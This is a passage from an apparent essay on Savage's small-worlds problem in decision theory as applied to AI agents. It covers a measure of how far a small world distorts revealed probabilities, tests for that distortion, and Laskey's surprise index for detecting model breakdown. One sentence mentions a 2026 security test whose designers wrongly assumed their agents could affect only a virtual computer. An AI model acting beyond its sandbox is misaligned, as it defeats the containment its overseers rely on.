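|---|---|---|---|
| Microcosm condition | Holds, because a win scores 1 whatever the opponent does | Fails, because heaters are worth more when the ferry stops | Very probably fails, by an unknown amount |
| Preferences survive refinement | Yes, for its score | Yes for the agent's own bets, but no for a model that gives heaters a single score of 4 | Unknown, since any discovery might reverse a choice |
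| Completed survey | Yes by Binmore's definition, though no machine has examined every game | Yes if the agent has thought through everything that can stop the ferry | No, because new evidence keeps appearing in forms nobody listed |
| True model considered | Yes for the rules, perhaps not for the opponent | Yes as described, but no if a strike can also stop the ferry and the agent ignores it | Very probably not |

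Refining the small world does not change the purchasing agent's own bets, because they already reflect how a storm affects the value of heaters. It does reverse the preference that the engineer reached by combining an accurate probability of 0.5 with a single score of 4. So whether this small world is adequate depends on whether someone wants the agent to bet well or wants to infer its beliefs from its bets.

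The chess program shows that leaving out the true model may do no harm. If the program assumes that its opponent plays perfectly but the opponent is a beginner, the problem is M-open. Even so, a strategy that forces a win against perfect play also wins against a beginner. The program may win more slowly than it could have, but this doesn't affect its score.

All the favorable verdicts about chess depend on the program being isolated. The designers of OpenAI's security test in July 2026 also thought that their agents could affect only a virtual computer. Nobody tries to isolate the research agent in this way, because it does its job by reading and writing online. Its prizes are also unlikely to satisfy the microcosm condition. For instance, an extra week of computing time is worth a great deal if the first experiments are promising, but almost nothing if a competitor has just published the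 answer.

### Measuring the distance from a microcosm

An exact equation is a harsh standard, because a small world can narrowly miss it and still be good enough to use. Savage's formula for Q, the probability that an agent's bets reveal, also provides a measure of how far a small world is from being a microcosm. Dividing both sides by P(B) gives

Q(B) / P(B) = E(h−g | B) / E(h−g).

Let d be the largest amount by which this ratio differs from 1, across all small-world events with positive probability. The relative error in Q is then at most d, and a pseudo-microcosm is a microcosm exactly when d is 0. Savage didn't state this result, but it follows from his formula by elementary algebra. P4 guarantees that every pair of prizes in a pseudo-microcosm gives the same d. The ratio for a combined event is a weighted average of the ratios for its parts, so only the narrowest events need to be checked.

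For the ferry, the ratios are 2/4 = 0.5 if it runs and 6/4 = 1.5 if it doesn't, so d is 0.5. If the heaters were worth 3.9 and 4.1 units, d would be 0.025. In the unit-square example with h = 1 + 4xy, the ratio rises from 0.5 at the left edge to 1.5 at the right, so d is again 0.5. The error for a broad event can be much smaller than d. The left half of the square, for example, has a ratio of 0.75.

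The absolute error is also limited. An event and its complement have errors of equal size, so Q(B) differs from P(B) by at most d times the smaller of P(B) and 1 − P(B), and so by at most d/2.

This limit gives a rule for using Q in a different decision. Suppose the payoffs of two acts depend only on the small-world state, and one act's advantage over the other varies by R units from its lowest value to its highest. Replacing P with Q changes the expected advantage by at most Rd/2. If one act's expected payoff under Q exceeds the other's by more than Rd/2, it also has the higher expected payoff under P.

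Sending the truck to meet the ferry would have gained 6 units or lost 4, so R is 10 and the limit is 2.5 units. Under Q, the expected loss was 1.5 units. That is within the limit, so the recommendation to keep the truck at home wasn't safe, and it was wrong. With d at 0.025, the limit falls to 0.125 units. The expected gain under Q is then 0.875 units, which is above the limit, so the engineer can send the truck with confidence.

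More evidence doesn't necessarily reduce the distortion. If d is below 1, the odds implied by Q differ from the true odds by a factor of at most (1 + d)/(1 − d), which is 3 for the ferry. The favorable report tripled both sets of odds, so they still differed by a factor of 3. More reports of this kind wouldn't change that factor either.

The ratio d can be much larger than 1. Suppose an emergency generator is worth 1 unit on an ordinary day and 100 units in a blackout, and the probability of a blackout is 0.001. The generator's average value is about 1.1 units, so d for a blackout is about 91. An agent whose prizes are generators will bet as though the probability of a blackout were 0.091. An open-ended AI is likely to face this kind of distortion, because prizes with many uses, such as cash and computing power, may be worth far more in a rare crisis than at other times.

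The measure makes the question precise, but it doesn't identify a single boundary. A d of 0.5 is harmless when one act is much better than the others and serious when two acts are close, so someone has to set the tolerance for each kind of decision. The measure also applies only to events that the small world already distinguishes, so it can't detect an error in the probability of an event that nobody included.

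### Tests that don't need the grand world

Computing d exactly is circular, because it requires the grand-world averages that a small world is meant to avoid. Some partial checks don't require those averages.

One can add prizes and see whether the ranking of events changes. In a microcosm, every pair of prizes reveals the same probability for a given event. Suppose one pair reveals a probability t times as large as another pair does. If neither pair had a distortion above d, then t could be at most (1 + d)/(1 − d). So at least one pair must have a distortion of (t − 1)/(t + 1) or more.

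For the ferry, betting heaters against nothing reveals a probability of 0.25, and betting the constant prize k against nothing reveals 0.5. The ratio t is therefore 2, so at least one of these pairs has a distortion of a third or more. Betting heaters against k reveals one sixth. Comparing this with 0.5 raises t to 3 and the minimum distortion to a half. The true distortion for heaters against k is two thirds, because the heaters' advantage over k is either 1 or 5 units and averages 3. An engineer could discover most of the distortion from the bets without knowing which of the three probabilities is the agent's real one.

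The test gives a minimum for the distortion but no maximum. If a storm triples the difference in value between every two prizes, all pairs will give the same result and t will be 1, even though the agent's bets greatly overstate the probability of a storm. Adding more prizes helps only if the weather affects some of them differently. An engineer who tests the purchasing agent with heaters, blankets and firewood may get three matching results because all three prizes keep people warm. If an AI's prizes are all sums of money, the test can't detect that money is worth less in a financial crisis.

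An agent can also add a little detail to its decision problem and see whether its choice changes. For example, the company's AI, which prefers to apply for a license, could distinguish early approval from late approval. It would still prefer to apply if the timing didn't affect the value of approval. But if it separated a government takeover from ordinary refusals, and a takeover were bad enough, its preference would reverse. Each added detail that leaves a preference unchanged is some evidence in its favor. But the AI can add only the details it thinks of, and it may not think of the dangerous ones.

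### When to abandon a small world

Savage mentioned that, besides ignoring distinctions between states, one might leave out some states altogether if the person considers them virtually impossible. Kathryn Laskey, a systems engineer, studied how a machine could notice that it had left out too much. (Her two papers described below date from the early 1990s.)

Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, supposes that a model depends on background assumptions that fail with a small probability ε. Let Pᵃ(e) be the probability of the evidence e under the model, and Pᵒ(e) its probability if the assumptions fail. After the agent observes e, the odds that the assumptions have failed are

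[ε / (1 − ε)] × [Pᵒ(e) / Pᵃ(e)].

Suppose the prior probability ε that the assumptions fail is 0.01, and the evidence e had a probability of 0.0001 under the model but would have had a probability Pᵒ(e) of 0.05 if the assumptions had failed. The odds that they failed are then 500/99, or about 5 to 1, so the model has probably broken down. But calculating Pᵒ(e) requires a detailed model of what happens when the assumptions fail, and the agent adopted the small world to avoid building one. Laskey points out that the agent would have to revise its model to find out whether to revise it.

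Laskey compares the current model with a "straw model", a simple alternative that the agent needn't believe but that should fit better when something goes wrong. The index of surprise is log₂(Pˢ(e)/Pᵃ(e)), where Pˢ(e) and Pᵃ(e) are the probabilities of the evidence e under the straw model and the current model. Laskey proves that if the current model is right, the probability that the index exceeds K is less than 2⁻ᴷ. An agent that checks a thousand cases a day and investigates whenever the index exceeds 10 should therefore expect less than one false alarm a day.

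Suppose the purchasing agent considers calm and stormy weather equally likely. Its model gives the ferry a 99 percent chance of running in calm weather and a 99 percent chance of stopping in a storm. One calm morning, the ferry doesn't run. The model gave this combination a probability of 0.005. A straw model that treats the weather and the ferry as unrelated gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is 50 times as much, so the index is about 5.6. The high index is only a sign that the agent's model may have left out another cause, such as a strike. It isn't a reason to adopt the straw model, since storms clearly do affect ferries.

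The computer scientist Finn Jensen and three co-authors proposed this comparison with an independence model in 1990. A slightly positive index is weak evidence against the agent's model, since Laskey gives an example in which the index is positive 55 percent of the time even though the model is correct. The agent must also choose its straw model in advance, because after the event anyone can invent a model that would have predicted exactly what happened.

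Laskey also suggests attaching "rebuttals" to parts of a model, which are conditions under which those parts no longer apply, such as "the crew is on strike". The agent can monitor these conditions directly or include a general rebuttal for causes it hasn't specified. A surprising observation may have a rare explanation that the model already covers, so the agent should look for independent evidence of that explanation before it rebuilds the model. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013) applies the surprise index to diagnostic networks, with a simplified two-layer network as the straw model, and recommends warning the user when the index is high.

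These alarms respond to failed predictions, so they can't detect the original problem with the heaters. The purchasing agent's forecasts of the weather and the ferry may be excellent while d remains at 0.5. A straw model also detects only the kinds of failure that it happens to fit. The research agent could use one to notice that several laboratories' results conflict in a way its own model can't explain, but it couldn't use one to estimate how valuable the new material would be in an economy unlike today's.

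After an alarm, the agent must decide whether to revise its model, since revision takes time and may turn up nothing. Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, treat constructing and revising small worlds as a higher-level decision problem. Lehner and Laskey, in *Towards a theory of small worlds*, explain why Bayesian decision theory offers little guidance on this problem. Its axioms imply that all of an agent's beliefs are already coherent, so an agent that satisfies them has no small worlds to construct or revise.

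The higher-level decision needs its own states and consequences. The research agent might list "I find a serious error" and "I find nothing", but it can't describe an error it hasn't found, so its estimate of what revision is worth depends on another small world. Savage suspected this kind of infinite regress. A fixed threshold for the surprise index would end the regress, but the agent would then be following a rule that it has not itself justified by expected utility.

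Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, asks what an agent can achieve by searching through small worlds one at a time. Her forecaster uses one model and compares it with one rival, switching whenever the rival has the higher probability given all the evidence. Although the forecaster never considers more than two models at once, its predictions approach those of the correct model if the set of models is finite and includes the correct one, and if the search returns to every model infinitely often. Laskey notes that this process can resemble the history of a science, with long periods of small adjustments and an occasional sudden change of theory.

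The result requires an M-closed problem, and it doesn't establish how long the search will take. Laskey remarks that real forecasters can't wait forever, so they need good ways to suggest which model to try next. The forecaster also has to keep all its past data to score each new model. A forecaster that discards past data must also assume that models that fit well now would have fit well in the past. The company's AI can't count on this if its own product launches change the market.

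More recent work drops the assumption that the agent's list includes a complete model. Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026) considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model accurately in full detail. An agent that cuts off such a tree has to put a subjective value on each point where it stops. These values play much the same role as Savage's prizes, each of which stands for everything that might happen afterwards. For example, if the battery material works, the research agent may cut off its tree at "we own the patent" and value that at 100 units. The patent may be worth far less in futures where a better material appears, and the agent may have been unable to model some of those futures.
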